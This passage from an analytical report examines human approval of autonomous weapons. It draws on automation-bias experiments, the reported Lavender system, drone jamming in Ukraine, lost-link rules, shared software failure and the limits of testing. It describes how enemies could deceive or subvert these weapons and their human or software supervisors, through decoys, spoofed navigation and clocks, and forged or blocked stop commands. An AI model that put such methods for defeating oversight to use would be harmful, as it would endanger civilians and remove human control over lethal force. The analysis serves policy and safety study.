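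Most of the story rests on Petrov's own memory, and his report could not have launched anything by itself, because people above him decided whether to retaliate. But unlike the Patriot crew, he had reasons for doubt that didn't come from the system that raised the alarm, and he had a few minutes to think about them. He was also lucky that the false alarm looked implausible. If the computer had displayed 500 launches, his best argument for doubting it would have become a reason to believe it, and an enemy who designs a deception will try to make it plausible.

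Famous cases can't show how often people catch a machine's errors, because armed forces investigate disasters but seldom investigate cases where an operator correctly ignored a false target.

### Experiments with bad advice

Researchers can measure automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, by giving people wrong advice and counting how many follow it. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest military experiment of this kind, with 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, they then received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the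 advice was right.

Participants changed their answer 23 per cent of the time. How readily they followed the AI depended on their knowledge and experience of the technology. The estimated chance of changing an answer was 20 per cent for people with the least, 25 per cent for those with a moderate amount, and 16 per cent for those with the most. A little familiarity seems to make people overconfident in AI. People who got every practice round wrong switched on AI advice more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those who got every round right.

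These figures measure participants' willingness to change an answer, and changing an answer isn't always a mistake. Participants got only 53 per cent of the practice rounds right, barely better than chance, so many had good reason to listen to advice from a system they believed had been extensively tested.

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier study. The comparison used the easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft against a printed guide. When the AI's advice was wrong, the cadets switched to its answer in an estimated 8 per cent of cases and the civilians in 18 per cent, after adjustment for practice scores, knowledge of AI and other differences.

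The cadets may have done better because of their training, as the researchers suggest, but the study can't establish this because the Army selects its cadets and the two groups took the test three years apart. The cadets also changed their answers almost twice as often when the adviser had supposedly been tested extensively. That is sensible when the adviser is reliable, but it would help an enemy who managed to deceive a well-tested system.

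Kahn and colleagues also report that people rejected correct advice in about 44 per cent of trials for cadets and 45 per cent for civilians, much more often than they accepted wrong advice. These percentages are probably too high. The advice was right in about half of the trials, so people would have had to reject correct advice roughly nine times out of ten. The number of trials suggests that the count includes trials in which the person had already given the right answer and had nothing to change.

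*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found far more deference. Participants saw eight aerial images in succession, each for 0.65 seconds and each with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One of the images then reappeared without its symbol. Participants had to remember the symbol, then heard a robot's opinion and decided whether to fire a missile. The researchers had reminded them that mistakes could kill children. The robot described itself as fallible, and its opinions were random.

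| | Laboratory experiment | Online experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| Correct before the robot's opinion | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Reversed the decision to kill or spare when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

The robot's appearance made little difference. In the online experiment, a machine that gave its opinion in a text box changed people's identifications nearly as often as a talking humanoid did. People were less willing to change an identification from civilian to enemy than from enemy to civilian, and those who changed their identifications had been less confident at the start.

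Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that their task does not resemble real targeting, and they did not recruit soldiers. Their participants also couldn't check their answers, because the symbol had gone and nobody told them whether earlier answers had been right. A second opinion was their only new information. In the West Point study, people could compare the aircraft with the guide, and they followed wrong advice much less often. The tasks and participants differed in other ways, but the contrast fits the idea that people defer to machines mainly when they can't check for themselves.

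People may also trust a machine's perception more than its moral judgement. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in military dilemmas, participants often wrote that they did not trust a computer's moral reasoning, and none described following the robot blindly. But people don't always know what has influenced them, so their explanations are weaker evidence than a count of changed decisions.

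### Approvals in seconds

In April 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972*, citing six unnamed intelligence officers, reported that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to mark up to 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. Some of the six said that officers spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the target was a man, although they knew that the system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases.

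The Israeli army denied this. It said it did not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one, that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues think the reports of approvals within seconds were probably wrong. They cite a later *Washington Post* article and attribute the problem to how much uncertainty commanders were willing to accept. Outsiders don't have the records that would settle the dispute.

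If the officers' account is accurate, a person approved every attack, but the approval was a weak safeguard. Checking that the target was a man would reveal that the army was about to bomb a woman by mistake, but not that the system had confused a militant with a male neighbour.

Other armies face similar pressure to approve targets quickly. The US military's Maven Smart System uses computer vision and other software to find possible targets. Kahn and colleagues write that 20 people in one Army corps used it to match the performance of an American targeting cell from the Iraq war that had more than 2,000. In the 2026 war with Iran, it reportedly gave senior commanders information within minutes that used to take hours or days. Commanders could use some of the time saved to check targets more carefully, but they can also use it to attack more targets. Americans for Responsible Innovation writes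 that mistakes have occurred in the campaign against Iran and that it is unclear whether analysts can properly assess the system's recommendations.

### What an approver adds

Suppose a machine wrongly flags 100 targets and a person reviews each one, so any resulting attack would count as having a human in the loop. A reviewer with independent information, such as a report from troops nearby, might catch 80 of the errors, while one who sees only the machine's false data might catch 10.

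To stop a wrongful engagement, the reviewer has to get through several steps, and the share of errors caught is the product of the success rates:

*c* = *t* × *i* × *r* × *a*

*t* is the share of errors that the reviewer has time to examine, and *i* is the share of those that the available information would expose. *r* is the share of exposed errors that the reviewer recognises, and *a* is the share of recognised errors for which the reviewer refuses the attack. The numbers in the table are invented to show how the steps combine.

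| Reviewer | *t* | *i* | *r* | *a* | Caught | Let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good conditions throughout | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 81 | 19 |
| Sees the same false picture | 0.95 | 0.12 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 10 | 90 |
| Rushed | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 26 | 74 |
| Middling throughout | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 24 | 76 |

Because the rates multiply, a high rate at one step can't make up for a low rate at another. If the available information exposes only 12 per cent of the errors, even a perfectly trained reviewer with unlimited time catches no more than 12 per cent. A reviewer who does fairly well at every step lets through three-quarters of the errors. This may be closer to ordinary practice than either extreme.

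Reviewers also refuse some attacks they should approve. If the machine also correctly flags 900 targets and the reviewer wrongly refuses 10 per cent of them, 90 real targets escape. Commanders will see this as a serious problem if those targets then attack their soldiers.

An enemy who knows that people review the targets can lower *i* by choosing deceptions that also work on people, such as Ukraine's wooden rocket launchers.

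An approver who sees the original video can notice that the software has mistaken a bus for a tank, even without knowing why. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that operators cannot detect in real time that an enemy has corrupted a model's training data. It is right about the corruption itself but too pessimistic about operators' ability to catch the resulting mistakes.

### When approval is worth having

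Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to require a decision window of at least five seconds before an autonomous weapon attacks, with waivers for commanders and exemptions for defensive systems that can't wait. It cites research suggesting that people need at least about three seconds to form even a minimal understanding of a situation, and that extra time helps little after about seven. But one of the studies tested drivers in automated cars, and someone deciding whether a man with a pole is surrendering probably needs longer than a driver looking at a familiar kind of road.

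The group calls five seconds a minimum that guarantees nothing. The Vincennes case supports that caution, since Rogers knew about the aircraft for four minutes and still misidentified it. Waiting is also much less risky with a drone hovering over a trench than with a ship's gun.

More time helps most when the approver can use it to learn something new, for example by checking a different sensor, calling a unit nearby or having the drone circle. Small changes to a display can help too. After the loss of Flight 655, Crowe recommended studying a way for the large screens on Aegis ships to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think about a decision before they see the AI's recommendation, so that it can't shape their first impression. An approver who has already judged a target to be a bus will at least notice if the AI disagrees.

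Training has to include machine errors, because people otherwise get used to the machine being right. Kahn and colleagues cite a research review which found that people made more errors of overreliance when automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. A reliable weapon could therefore make its approvers less alert when an enemy deceives it. Airports deal with a similar problem by inserting fake weapons into screeners' X-ray images, and an army could insert false targets in exercises. The exercises should also be stressful. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Air Incident* reported in 1988 that government auditors had criticized operational tests of Aegis for lacking the kind of stress training that might have prepared crews for such a fight.

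Approvers also need the authority to refuse and confidence that their superiors will support them if they do. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate USS Stark with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. Afterwards the US military told its captains in the Gulf that they did not have to be shot at before firing, and stressed their duty to protect their ships. This made hesitation look more dangerous to a captain than a mistake. After the Vincennes shot down the airliner, Crist sent the air-defence adviser a letter of censure for failing to check his information, but the Secretary of Defense had it withdrawn. Approvers who expect blame for delay, but little for a wrongful engagement, will tend to approve.

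Requiring human approval should prevent the most harm when weapons search slowly for people and have a working video link to someone who knows the area and can say no. It will prevent much less when attacks take seconds, when the approver sees only a label and a score, or when one person must review hundreds of targets. An enemy can also attack the approval system.

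## Does removing the human make a weapon harder or easier to attack?

Removing the human makes a weapon harder to jam and, if its designers also remove the radio, harder to take over in flight. It does not prevent an enemy from deceiving the weapon, and it makes a successful attack harder to stop. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends mainly on how long the weapon flies, how many targets it can attack, and how many other weapons run the same software.

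### The case for cutting the link

A person can approve an attack only if the weapon can send out a picture and receive an answer. An enemy can jam the link so that the answer never arrives, forge the answer, or locate the people sending it. A directional antenna shows which way a signal comes from, and two in different places show where it starts. Drone crews in Ukraine therefore often put their antennas well away from their shelters. A weapon with no radio avoids these risks, and its crew can leave after the launch.

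Jamming is the most serious of these problems because it works best close to the target. In open air, a radio signal's strength falls with the square of the distance. Suppose an operator 10 kilometres from a drone and a jammer 250 metres from it transmit with equal power on the same frequency. At the drone, the jammer's signal is (10,000 / 250)² = 1,600 times as strong as the operator's. The link can therefore work for most of the flight and then fail as the drone approaches its target.

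Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to require human approval, but it considers cut communications the strongest operational argument for autonomy. A weapon that needs approval may do nothing once the enemy cuts the link. An army that insists on approval could then lose ground and soldiers to one that doesn't. The group adds that nobody can correct a mistake while the link is down.

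Hijacking is a weaker reason than jamming to cut the link between a weapon and its operator. Jamming happens every day in Ukraine, but there is no public case of an enemy taking over an armed military drone. An army that cuts the link to avoid hijacking gives up control to prevent an attack that seems rare.

### Guidance for the last few seconds

The best evidence on how armies respond to jamming is *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). It draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and Ukrainian and American manufacturers. Russian troops protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that cover a radius of roughly 200 to 300 metres. Ukrainian crews get past them with terminal guidance, the software behind what soldiers call last-mile autonomy.

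Once the operator has marked the target, one program follows it in the camera image and another flies the drone. If the operator marks the target from outside the jammer's range, the drone can keep flying towards it after the link fails. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, charges $50 to $100 for a camera and small computer that do this. The software guides the drone for the last 100 to 1,000 metres, according to Euromaidan Press' *We try anything that can kill more Russians*. At 20 metres per second, that takes 5 to 50 seconds.

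CSIS reports that this kind of guidance raises the success rate of drone strikes from about 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent. If each drone has a chance *p* of success, a crew needs an average of 1/*p* drones per hit, so going from 15 to 75 per cent cuts the number from 6.7 to 1.3. This roughly matches the same study's finding that one or two drones can now do what used to take eight or nine.

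These figures come from interviews, some with companies that sell the guidance, and nobody ran a controlled comparison. Good pilots also gain much less from the software. CSIS found that missions with small, cheap drones typically succeeded 10 to 15 per cent of the time, but highly skilled pilots already managed 30 to 50 per cent. Jakub Jajcay, a former Slovak officer who flew radio-controlled attack drones in Ukraine, wrote in *War on the Rocks* in June 2025 that 43 per cent of his team's sorties hit their target. The figure was between 20 and 30 per cent if he included missions the team had called off in advance.

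Sources also disagree about moving targets. Manufacturers told CSIS that the VGI-9, a popular guidance system, could hit vehicles travelling at up to 80 kilometres an hour. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* reported that Ukraine's AI drones "can’t hit moving trucks yet". Both claims could be true if the system works on a test range but fails in smoke and bad light.

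Newer figures measure the technology's spread more than its performance. Of the nearly 2 million drones Ukraine bought in 2024, about 10,000 had AI guidance. Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS study, estimated that Ukraine wanted AI guidance on at least half of the drones it bought in 2025 (Breaking Defense, 2025). One Ukrainian manufacturer, NORDA Dynamics, has reportedly delivered more than 50,000 guidance modules to front-line units. The defence ministry claimed a tenfold rise in successful AI-guided strikes for 2026, but that rise could come entirely from using more of these drones, with no improvement in accuracy.

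A hit rate also doesn't measure wrongful engagements. It measures how often the drone reached what the operator marked, so hitting a civilian van counts as a success if the operator marked it.

### Control by cable

Jamming also led both sides to use fibre-optic drones, which keep the human in control until impact. Each drone unwinds a hair-thin glass cable as it flies. The cable carries video to the operator and commands to the drone, and radio jamming does not affect it. Russia began using these drones in large numbers in 2024, and Ukraine followed.

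Hijacking the drone through its cable would require physical access to the cable or the control station. The operator's commands also don't reveal a position by radio, although soldiers can sometimes follow the cable back to the launch site. The cable can snag on trees or break, and a longer one weighs more, leaving less capacity for explosives. Common spools hold about 10 to 20 kilometres of fibre, which is enough to reach trenches and supply roads near the front but not a refinery 1,000 kilometres away.

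Within that range, fibre-optic drones weaken the claim that jamming forces armies to remove the human, because a person can watch the whole attack over the cable, usually with a sharper picture than analogue radio provides.

### Guiding a weapon and choosing its target

The Ukrainian hit rates that supporters of autonomous weapons often cite come from drones whose operators had chosen the target. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) found that both sides were adding limited functions, such as terminal guidance and locking on to targets, on the way to full autonomy. Under the US definition, drones with only these functions are semi-autonomous weapons. If a jammer blocks drone signals within 250 metres of a tank, an army has a good reason to automate the last 12 seconds of flight, but not to let the software decide that the tank is the target, because the operator can do that from further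 out.

Jamming is a reason to let a weapon select its own target only when the jamming covers the whole area the weapon has to search. CSIS describes a belt of electronic warfare about 60 kilometres wide along the Russian border, and hills and buildings can block a radio signal even without a jammer. A distant refinery still doesn't require machine selection, because planners can choose it weeks in advance and give the drone its coordinates. Moving targets, such as missile launchers or supply convoys far behind the front, are harder. RSIS (2026), a publication of a Singaporean school of international studies, describes how intermediate-range Ukrainian drones can loiter over long, lightly guarded roads and hunt for convoys. It says AI-assisted guidance adds to the defenders' problems by making electronic warfare less useful.

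Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, argues in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) that even this case does not require full autonomy. He points out that communications are rarely all or nothing. A drone could find a radar by itself, send back one image over a slow link, and wait for approval from a person in a nearby vehicle or aircraft.

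A slow link resists jamming better because the receiver can collect more energy for each bit. Live video may need 2 million bits per second. If the drone sends only 2,000 bits per second, spread over the same band of frequencies, the link can tolerate jamming about 1,000 times as strong. At that speed, a 10-kilobyte still picture takes 40 seconds to arrive. Moving the approver from 10 kilometres away to 1 kilometre also makes the received signals 100 times as strong.

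This would work against a parked launcher. But a truck travelling at 15 metres per second would be 600 metres away by the time the picture arrived, and the approver could judge much less from a single image than from a video. A person 1 kilometre from the drone is also in danger, which defeats one of the purposes of sending a drone. An army can therefore attack some targets only by letting the machine choose. There are far fewer of these targets than the argument from jamming implies, and most are vehicles rather than people on foot.

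### What the weapon loses with the link

In April 1999, during NATO's air war over Kosovo, the crew of an American F-15E launched a missile at what their headquarters believed was a Serbian radar. The weapons officer steered it using video from a camera in its nose. Scharre recounts that the picture cleared 12 seconds before impact and showed what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the officer steered the missile into an empty field. The crew's recording later showed an Orthodox church and no identifiable radar.

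The officer caught this mistake in time because he noticed something nobody had told him to look for. But people had also made the mistake, by supplying the coordinates. An autonomous weapon that homed on radar emissions might have found nothing to attack at the church. The example therefore supports keeping a link to the weapon more than it supports having people choose the targets.

A link also lets an army call the weapon back when circumstances change, for example when enemy soldiers surrender, friendly troops capture the position early, or a ceasefire begins. The longer a weapon flies, the more likely such a change becomes. Scharre compares two weapons that attack radars, the American HARM missile and the Israeli Harpy. The HARM flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that its crew has chosen, while the Harpy searches a wide area for more than two and a half hours. If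 a fault makes both attack the wrong radars, either crew can stop launching after the first bad result, but the Harpy's crew may be unable to recall those already in the air.

A weapon that ignores orders causes trouble even if it never attacks anything by mistake. Scharre credits John Borrie, a United Nations researcher, with comparing it to a guard dog that has stopped obeying. The army that launched it would have to keep its own troops out of the area.

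Scharre also writes that cutting the link closes one route to hackers, but malicious software can still get in during maintenance or on a removable drive. He calls full autonomy "a strange choice" for an army that fears hackers, because it makes a successful attack less likely but much more harmful.

Scharre's conclusion depends on how many times the weapon can attack. As an invented example, suppose a reusable drone with a link has a 2 per cent chance of takeover on a mission, and would make five wrongful engagements before its crew regained control. The expected number is 0.02 × 5 = 0.1 per mission. If cutting the link reduced the chance to 0.5 per cent, but the drone would then make 40 wrongful engagements before running out of ammunition, the expected number would double to 0.2. A small drone that explodes on its first target can make only one wrongful engagement either way, so cutting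 the link would reduce the expected number from 0.02 to 0.005. Scharre's argument therefore applies best to large weapons that can attack many times, which most of the cheap drones in Ukraine can't do.

### The stop command

One compromise is to let the weapon attack by itself but keep a receiver so that its owner can stop it. However, an enemy could also hack the weapon through that receiver.

Designers can limit what an enemy gains by breaking into the weapon's radio link. If the receiver accepts only "stop" and "return", and never a new target or new software, someone who steals the key can disable the weapon but can't redirect it. Short messages in a fixed format also leave less room for mistakes in the program that reads them. If the weapon never transmits, the enemy can't locate it by its radio signals. But then the owner can't see what it is doing either, and may learn of a mistake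 only when someone on the ground reports it.

Jamming is harder to deal with because, even with encryption, the designer has to decide what the weapon does when it receives no signal. Under one rule, the weapon keeps attacking unless it receives a stop command. An enemy who jams the receiver, or a hill that blocks the signal, then removes the safeguard. Under the opposite rule, the weapon may attack only while it keeps receiving a signed permission, perhaps once a minute. Jamming then stops the weapon from attacking. The first rule suits a commander who worries more about missing targets, and the second suits one who worries more about wrongful attacks.

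Scharre describes three ways a weapon can respond to a lost link. A fail-safe weapon attacks only targets that a person has already authorised. A fail-dangerous weapon may also use limited force to defend itself. A fail-deadly weapon may attack new targets that nobody has approved. An army can truthfully describe a fail-deadly weapon as supervised, even though the enemy can end that supervision by jamming the link.

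A stop command also fails if the enemy has corrupted the software that should carry it out. Scharre notes that today's supervised weapons, such as ships' guns, usually have crews beside them, who control them through wires and can physically disable them if something goes wrong. A remote supervisor can intervene only through software. Designers could connect the stop receiver to a separate circuit that cuts power to the firing mechanism, so that corrupted targeting software couldn't override it, but the stop signal would still have to reach the receiver.

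If every weapon accepts the same stop signal, one forged signal could also stop the entire fleet during a battle. Giving each weapon its own key prevents this, but the owner then has to send hundreds of separate messages in an emergency.

### Four designs compared

The table assumes a radio link in the first three designs.

| Design | Jamming | Takeover | Spoofed position | Deceived recognition |
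|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote control | The operator loses the weapon | An enemy with the link or control station can fly it and fire | The operator may recognise the wrong place on video | Good decoys work; patterns that fool only software don't |
| Approval of each attack | No new attacks; one already approved may continue | An enemy can forge approvals or alter software before launch | The approver may notice, if the picture shows enough of the surroundings | The approver can reject absurd errors but may accept good decoys |
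| Supervised autonomy | The supervisor can't intervene; the weapon stops or continues, depending on its lost-link rule | An enemy can forge or block the stop command, or alter software | The supervisor has to notice before the weapon fires | The weapon attacks unless the supervisor reacts in time |
| No contact after launch | No command link to jam | No radio route in flight; nobody can undo tampering done earlier | Nobody can notice | Nobody can notice |

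No design is best against every kind of attack, so the choice depends on what the enemy is good at. A weapon with no contact after launch is the best choice against an enemy with many jammers and little time to prepare, and the worst against one that has captured several copies and knows where the next ones will fly.

Kallenborn argues in *Swords and Shields* that the unreliability of autonomous weapons may favour the defence, because defenders can more easily arrange the surroundings to cause problems for an attacker's machines. In an extreme case, he writes, manipulation could make the weapons fire on their own side. The evidence on printed patterns suggests that this would be difficult to do to a camera-guided drone, but decoys require much less skill.

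Supervised autonomy, the middle position between human approval and full autonomy, can combine the weaknesses of both. It keeps a communications link that an enemy can attack, and it gives the person less time to decide than an approval requirement would. It makes most sense where the supervisor is next to the weapon and the targets are missiles.

### One flaw in every weapon

Scharre considers shared failure a key difference between a force of people and a force of autonomous weapons. People make different mistakes, but weapons running the same software share its flaws, including any that make them attack friendly trucks or let an enemy hack them.

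He measures the danger by a weapon's damage potential, meaning the harm it could do before someone corrects it. This depends on its explosive power and its kind of target, on how fast and how far it can attack, on how much ammunition it carries, and on how long a correction takes. For a whole fleet, the number of weapons matters too. If *N* weapons with the same flaw each make *r* wrongful engagements an hour on average, and it takes *T* hours to halt them, the expected total is

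*N* × *r* × *T*

If 500 weapons each make 0.2 wrongful engagements an hour and it takes three hours to halt them, they make 500 × 0.2 × 3 = 300. A single weapon would average 0.6 in that time, which its owner might attribute to bad luck. If the owner could halt all 500 after six minutes, the total would be 10.

The formula applies only if each weapon can attack repeatedly. If each one explodes on its first target, and wrongful attacks occur at random at the same rate, the expected total is 500 × (1 − e^(−0.6)), or about 226 wrongful attacks, which is still a disaster.

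Shared faults have already disabled military equipment. Scharre describes how eight American F-22 fighters, on their first deployment to the Pacific, lost their onboard computers when they crossed the International Date Line. Testing had not revealed the fault, even though everyone knew where the line was. The Air Force nearly lost the aircraft. Because they didn't attack anyone, the incident is evidence that identical software fails together, but it isn't evidence that such failures are violent.

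A weapon with a low error rate can still make many errors if it has enough chances to make them. Scharre imagines a weapon that attacks friendly forces once in 10,000 encounters. According to a Pentagon advisory panel he cites, Patriot batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. At Scharre's imagined rate, 2 million encounters would produce 200 attacks on friendly aircraft.

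Two of the Patriots' 11 engagements in that campaign shot down friendly aircraft. Scharre claims only that the crews could see that something had gone wrong and stop the batteries from doing it again, not that they prevented mistakes. He thinks the misidentification that destroyed the British Tornado would probably have recurred if the system had been working alone.

But he overstates the difference between varied people and identical machines. Soldiers share training, orders and rumours, and several people aboard the Vincennes believed the same false report about an airliner. If the same software mislabels the picture shown to 500 approvers, many of them may make the same mistake.

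### Varied software, small numbers and short missions

An army can reduce the danger of shared failure without putting a person in the loop by lowering any term in the formula. Twenty weapons with the same flaw, flying for 15 minutes, would make 20 × 0.2 × 0.25 = 1 wrongful engagement. Limits on time and area provide much of the reduction, and a permission that lapses helps too. If the 500 weapons in the example had to stop attacking five minutes after their last signed permission, and their owner stopped renewing it as soon as the flaw appeared, they would make about 8 wrongful engagements instead of 300.

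Using varied software replaces a rare, large failure with smaller, more frequent ones. Suppose any one targeting program has a 1 per cent chance of containing the flaw. If all 500 weapons run that program, there is a 1 per cent chance of 300 wrongful engagements, so the expected number is 3. If the army instead uses ten independent programs on 50 weapons each, the expected number is still 3, but the chance that at least one program has the flaw rises to about 10 per cent, and each flawed program causes 30 wrongful engagements. Most armies would probably accept that, since they can investigate a small failure and ground the remaining weapons of that type.

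Variety also makes some kinds of deception harder. A pattern designed to fool one model may work poorly on another, as happened with the simulated roof decals. An enemy may therefore need a different decal for each program, although one good plywood tank could fool them all.

Programs that look separate may not be independent. CSIS found that Ukrainian companies save time and money by building on open-source autopilots and existing computer-vision models, so rival products may share the same flaw. Mass production reduces variety further. If an army buys 50,000 guidance modules from one company, any flaw in the design affects all of them. Ten programs also cost more to test than one, so an army with a fixed budget might test each less thoroughly.

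Limiting the number of weapons is the hardest condition to keep. Ukraine wants autonomy partly because it has fewer soldiers than Russia, and cheap weapons are useful to it largely because it can send so many. An army under pressure will therefore want to relax the conditions that make shared failure tolerable.

### When autonomous weapons face each other

Autonomous weapons on opposing sides could also start or widen a fight that neither side wanted. On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of American shares lost nearly 10 per cent of its value within minutes. Investigators still disagree about the cause, but automated trading programs at least made the fall worse by reacting to one another faster than people could intervene. Scharre fears a "flash war" of the same kind. A drone patrolling a tense border might misread a manoeuvre as an attack and fire, and the other side's drones might fire back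 before either government knew.

Peter Eckersley of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, thought the greatest danger of military AI was accidental clashes between automated systems, according to ITPro's *Systems 'attacking each other by accident' the greatest risk of military AI*. The Arms Control Association's *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’* adds that small, stealthy weapons or swarms could make surprise attacks easier. A government that feared for its nuclear forces might then respond more quickly to a false alarm.

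The evidence for a flash war is mostly analogy. There is no public case of two autonomous weapons starting a conflict, and the use of drones in Ukraine is weak evidence about the danger because the two countries are already at war. The risk is greatest in a crisis before any shooting, when one mistaken attack could change what both governments decide. Requiring human approval would slow the exchange then, and the delay would do little harm when the targets are not about to strike.

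Stock exchanges reduced their version of the problem with circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices fall too fast. On one day in August 2015, the breakers tripped more than 1,000 times. Nobody can halt two armies the way an exchange can halt all its traders at once. A government can program its own weapons to pause after a first exchange of fire, but it will hesitate unless it expects the other side's weapons to pause too.

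## What can design and testing guarantee?

Designers can guarantee a few simple facts about an autonomous weapon, for example that it will fly for no more than ten minutes or attack no more than once, but they can't guarantee that its software will recognise every target correctly. Tests can show that mistakes are rare in the conditions tested, but an enemy can look for conditions that weren't tested, and a software update can make the results out of date.

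### Limits on what a weapon can do

An operating limit is most reliable when it depends on something simpler than the software it restrains. A timer that cuts power to the firing circuit works even if the weapon has misidentified a bus as a tank. Engineers can do something similar in software with runtime assurance, which the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists among its best practices. A small program, which people can check thoroughly, monitors a complex one and overrides it when it is about to break a limit.

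Restricting a weapon to attacking equipment removes most judgements about intent, which prevents many mistakes about people who are surrendering, fleeing or carrying a pipe. But the weapon still has to recognise equipment correctly, and people may be inside it or beside it. Enemy troops can respond by moving on foot or carrying mortars in ordinary vans. If the weapon homes on radar, they can put a cheap transmitter on the roof of a clinic and blame the weapon's owner for the strike.

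Confining a weapon to a bounded area keeps its recognition errors away from places where they would kill civilians. False navigation signals can defeat a boundary that exists only in software, as with the drone that drifts from the valley to the market town. A small battery limits a drone's range even when its navigation is spoofed. If the drone flies at 20 metres per second and its battery lasts ten minutes, it can't get more than 12 kilometres from its launch point in still air. An enemy that learns the boundary from captured weapons can still park its launchers just outside it.

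A time limit reduces the risk from changes that the weapon can't detect, such as a ceasefire or the arrival of refugees, and gives a hijacker less time to use the weapon. An enemy could respond by hiding until the time runs out or by attacking the clock. Satellite navigation receivers supply the time as well as the position, so spoofing could make a weapon that relies on one calculate that it has only just taken off. The weapon needs an independent clock to prevent this.

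A cap on the number of attacks limits the damage whatever the cause. In the earlier example of a drone with no radio link, a 0.5 per cent chance of takeover, with 40 wrongful engagements if it happened, gave an expected 0.2 wrongful engagements per mission. A cap of three attacks reduces that to 0.015, provided the counter is a separate circuit that a hijacker can't reset. But an enemy could then use up all the drone's attacks with three plywood decoy tanks.

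Holding fire when sensors disagree protects against decoys and printed patterns that fool only one of them, but it also gives the enemy an easy way to stop the weapon from attacking. Smoke in front of the camera or an insulating cover over the engine may be enough to make the sensors disagree, so a tank crew wouldn't need a convincing disguise. An attack drone that holds fire wastes a mission, but if a ship's gun holds fire when a missile is a few seconds away, the ship may be lost.

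Self-deactivation makes a weapon harmless after its mission, usually by running down a battery that it needs to fire. This protects anyone who later finds the weapon, and if it also erases its keys and software, a captured copy is less useful. A 1996 protocol on landmines set a numerical precedent with its limits for anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter. At most one in ten may fail to destroy itself within 30 days, and a backup must ensure that no more than one in a thousand still works after 120 days. An enemy might trigger self-deactivation early, for example by jamming the link of a weapon that shuts down when it loses contact.

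US policy already calls for some of these limits, including a bounded area and a way to stop an attack (letter from the Office of Senator Gallego, 2026).

### How many clean trials are enough?

Suppose testers run *n* independent trials and the weapon makes no mistakes. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Statisticians take the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate to be the value of *p* at which a clean run would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

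(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

The approximation is poor for ten trials, so the table gives the exact figure for that case. The weapon may be much better than the bound, but the trials don't show that it is.

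At one trial every 15 minutes, day and night, 30,000 trials take more than ten months. If the weapon fails once, the testers need about 47,000 trials in total, with no other failures, to support the same claim.

The trials also have to be independent. Thirty thousand frames from one video count as fewer than 30,000 independent trials, because the software's errors tend to repeat from frame to frame. If the frames come from 100 scenes, and the software gets every frame in a scene right or every frame wrong, the testers have only 100 independent trials and a bound of 3 per cent.

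This method works well for the batteries in self-deactivating mines. Testers can run down 3,000 of them in a warehouse to support a failure rate below one in a thousand, and an enemy can't recharge a mine's battery by manipulating what its sensors detect.

### An opponent who chooses the conditions

A set of trials measures an average. If *c* stands for a combination of conditions, *w*(*c*) for the share of trials run in it, and *f*(*c*) for the chance of failure in it, the trials estimate

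Σ *w*(*c*) × *f*(*c*)

An enemy who finds a weakness can create the conditions in which the weapon is most likely to fail. Suppose a detector always mistakes vehicles with a particular roof marking for enemy trucks, and the marking appears in one in a million random trials. There is a 97 per cent chance that 30,000 trials will never include it. The testers then report a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, but an enemy who paints the marking on buses can make the weapon fail every time.

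An enemy may have reason to provoke a wrongful engagement even if it gains nothing on the battlefield. A letter from the Office of Senator Gallego warns that a foreign power could deliberately trigger an accident with a hastily fielded American weapon, because an ally whose civilians died might then close its bases or airspace to US forces. The letter gives no evidence that anyone has planned this.

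Testers can respond by deliberately searching for conditions that make the weapon fail. If a skilled team attacks a weapon for six months and finds no way to deceive it, that is good evidence that enemies with similar skill, time and information would fail too, though a better-informed enemy might succeed in a week. The team's attempts aren't random samples, so 3/*n* doesn't apply, and no other formula turns them into a failure rate.

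### After a software update

Clean trials, those without a failure, are evidence about the version of the software that was tested. Retraining a detector can change all its weights, and therefore its response to any image, so a strict tester would start counting clean trials again from zero. An army that retrained its detector every month would need about 1,000 clean trials a day to keep claiming a failure rate below 1 in 10,000.

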